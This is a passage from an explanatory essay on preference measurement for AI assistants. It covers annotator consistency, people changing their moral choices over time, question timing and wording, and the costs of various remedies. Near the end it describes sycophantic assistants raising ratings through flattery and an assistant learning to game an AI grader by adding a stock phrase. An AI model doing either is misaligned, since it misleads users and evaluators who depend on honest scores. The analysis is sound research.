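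It is also doubtful that the people removed were the unreliable ones. The measure compares someone's ratings of different prompts on the same theme, not their repeated answers to the same question, and Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous. An annotator who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 counts as perfectly consistent on that theme, while one who gives a 10 to a question about prevention and a 90 to a request for methods counts as less consistent. The second annotator may have read more carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way would produce better reward models.

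### When people change their minds

Repeating the same question is a cleaner test, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) did this with a serious moral choice. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, based on eight facts such as the patients' dependent children, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices. Six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the facts in a different order and the patients on opposite sides. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

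On average, people changed their answer to the same scenario about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the facts supported different answers. They were also less consistent when their other answers suggested they found the choice close, and when they took longer to answer. This fits the view that people construct their preferences in hard cases and have a ready answer in easy ones.

Keswani and colleagues then trained small models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because if someone picks patient A four times out of five, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong a fifth of the time. But in three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group got worse as time passed after training. Random inconsistency would make a model equally inaccurate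 every day, so the way these people decided had probably changed.

A developer who knows this still has to decide which answers to follow. Many of the more stable participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions. The later answers are better if these participants had worked out what mattered to them, but they may just have grown tired of reading about eight facts per patient, in which case the earlier answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. But those reasons may be unreliable too, since people in the choice blindness experiments fluently explained choices they had never made.

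The same uncertainty affects any rule that prefers later reports. A traveller who approves of plan B in May and regrets it in June may have learned something about the plan, or may just be reacting to the arrival of the credit card bill.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest precaution is to ask more than one version of the question. A company can randomise when it asks, so that some users answer after the chat and others after the trip, and can randomise the wording in the same way. Comparing the answers shows how much timing and wording affect them, but this requires many answers. If a company divides users equally between two assistants and two questions, the margin of error for the change in one assistant's lead from one question to the other is twice the margin for its overall lead. Detecting a change as large as the lead therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting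 the lead itself.

An average over the questions depends on the share of users who answer each one, which the company has to choose, so the result isn't neutral. The frank assistant is half a point behind after the chat and a point and a half ahead after the trip, so it leads by half a point if equal numbers of users answer each question. If three-quarters of users answer after the chat, the two assistants tie.

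Reporting the range avoids this. The company would say that the frank assistant's lead is between −0.5 and +1.5 points, depending on when it asks. This takes no extra work once the company has randomised the questions, and it shows readers that timing matters. But the range covers only the questions the company thought of and was willing to ask, and if the range includes zero, the company can't tell from it which assistant to release.

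A stricter rule would count an assistant as better only if it leads under every question, much as Bernheim and Rangel rank one option above another only when no choice goes the other way. Training could similarly reward an assistant by its lowest score across the questions, so that flattery that raises scores only in the first five minutes would gain nothing. But one badly designed question, or chance, can block a real improvement. If a better assistant has an independent 90% chance of leading on each of five questions, it will lead on all five only 59% of the time. Requiring unanimity also doesn't protect against an error that all the questions share, as with the measures OpenAI used before its April update.

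Asking the same annotator a question more than once can reveal noise. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that this adds 5 to 10% to the cost of annotation. In their example, 10,000 ratings cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them costs another $250. They estimate that the extra cost rises to 15 to 25% with reworded questions, and to at least 50% for a full programme with interviews and a retest a week or two later. Annotators need to answer afresh rather than confirm an earlier answer, since Wu's participants seldom objected to a false record of their choice. An annotator who passes every check may still have misunderstood the question in the same way each time.

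Ratings and comparisons can also make up for each other's weaknesses. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) examines how to find the best few of many candidates, such as AI models or job applicants, with a limited number of judgments. Thumbs ratings take little effort and quickly separate good candidates from bad ones, but they distinguish poorly between candidates of similar quality, and a thumbs up means different things to different people. Comparisons separate close candidates better, but 100 candidates form 4,950 possible pairs, most of which aren't worth comparing. Goldberger and Rudi's method therefore tends to start with ratings and move towards comparisons among the candidates near the cut-off. In simulations, it did better than the few existing alternatives.

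The method assumes that each candidate has a single underlying quality and that ratings and comparisons both reflect it. If people notice different things when comparing than when rating, as Bansal and colleagues suspected, combining their answers will mix two standards without showing that they conflict. A company could use the method to save money once it has checked that ratings and comparisons broadly agree. Ratings can also show that a traveller who prefers one of two plans considers both useless, which a comparison can't show.

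Showing people both versions of a question is slower and more personal. The company could tell a traveller that they gave the assistant an 8 after the chat and a 5 after the trip, and ask which number better describes how well it served them. Students who saw their own inconsistent answers about investments often revised them, so this may resolve many conflicts caused by oversight. But the company has to contact users again, many will ignore the message, and its wording can influence the answer. It also doesn't help someone who still believes what a sycophantic assistant told them.

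For those cases, the company needs evidence other than the user's verdict. It can check whether the hotel has the reservation, whether the museum is open on the day of the visit, and whether the assistant corrected a false statement or agreed with it. A booking is easy to check, but advice about a marriage is hard to check at best, and someone has to decide what would count as good advice. Such checks also cover only part of what matters, because every booking can be correct for a trip the traveller didn't want.

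Developers can train an assistant to pass these checks too, so shallow checks are risky. Sharma and colleagues used an AI grader to decide whether replies were disempowering. They found that it sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently because one included a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained to score well with that grader could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.
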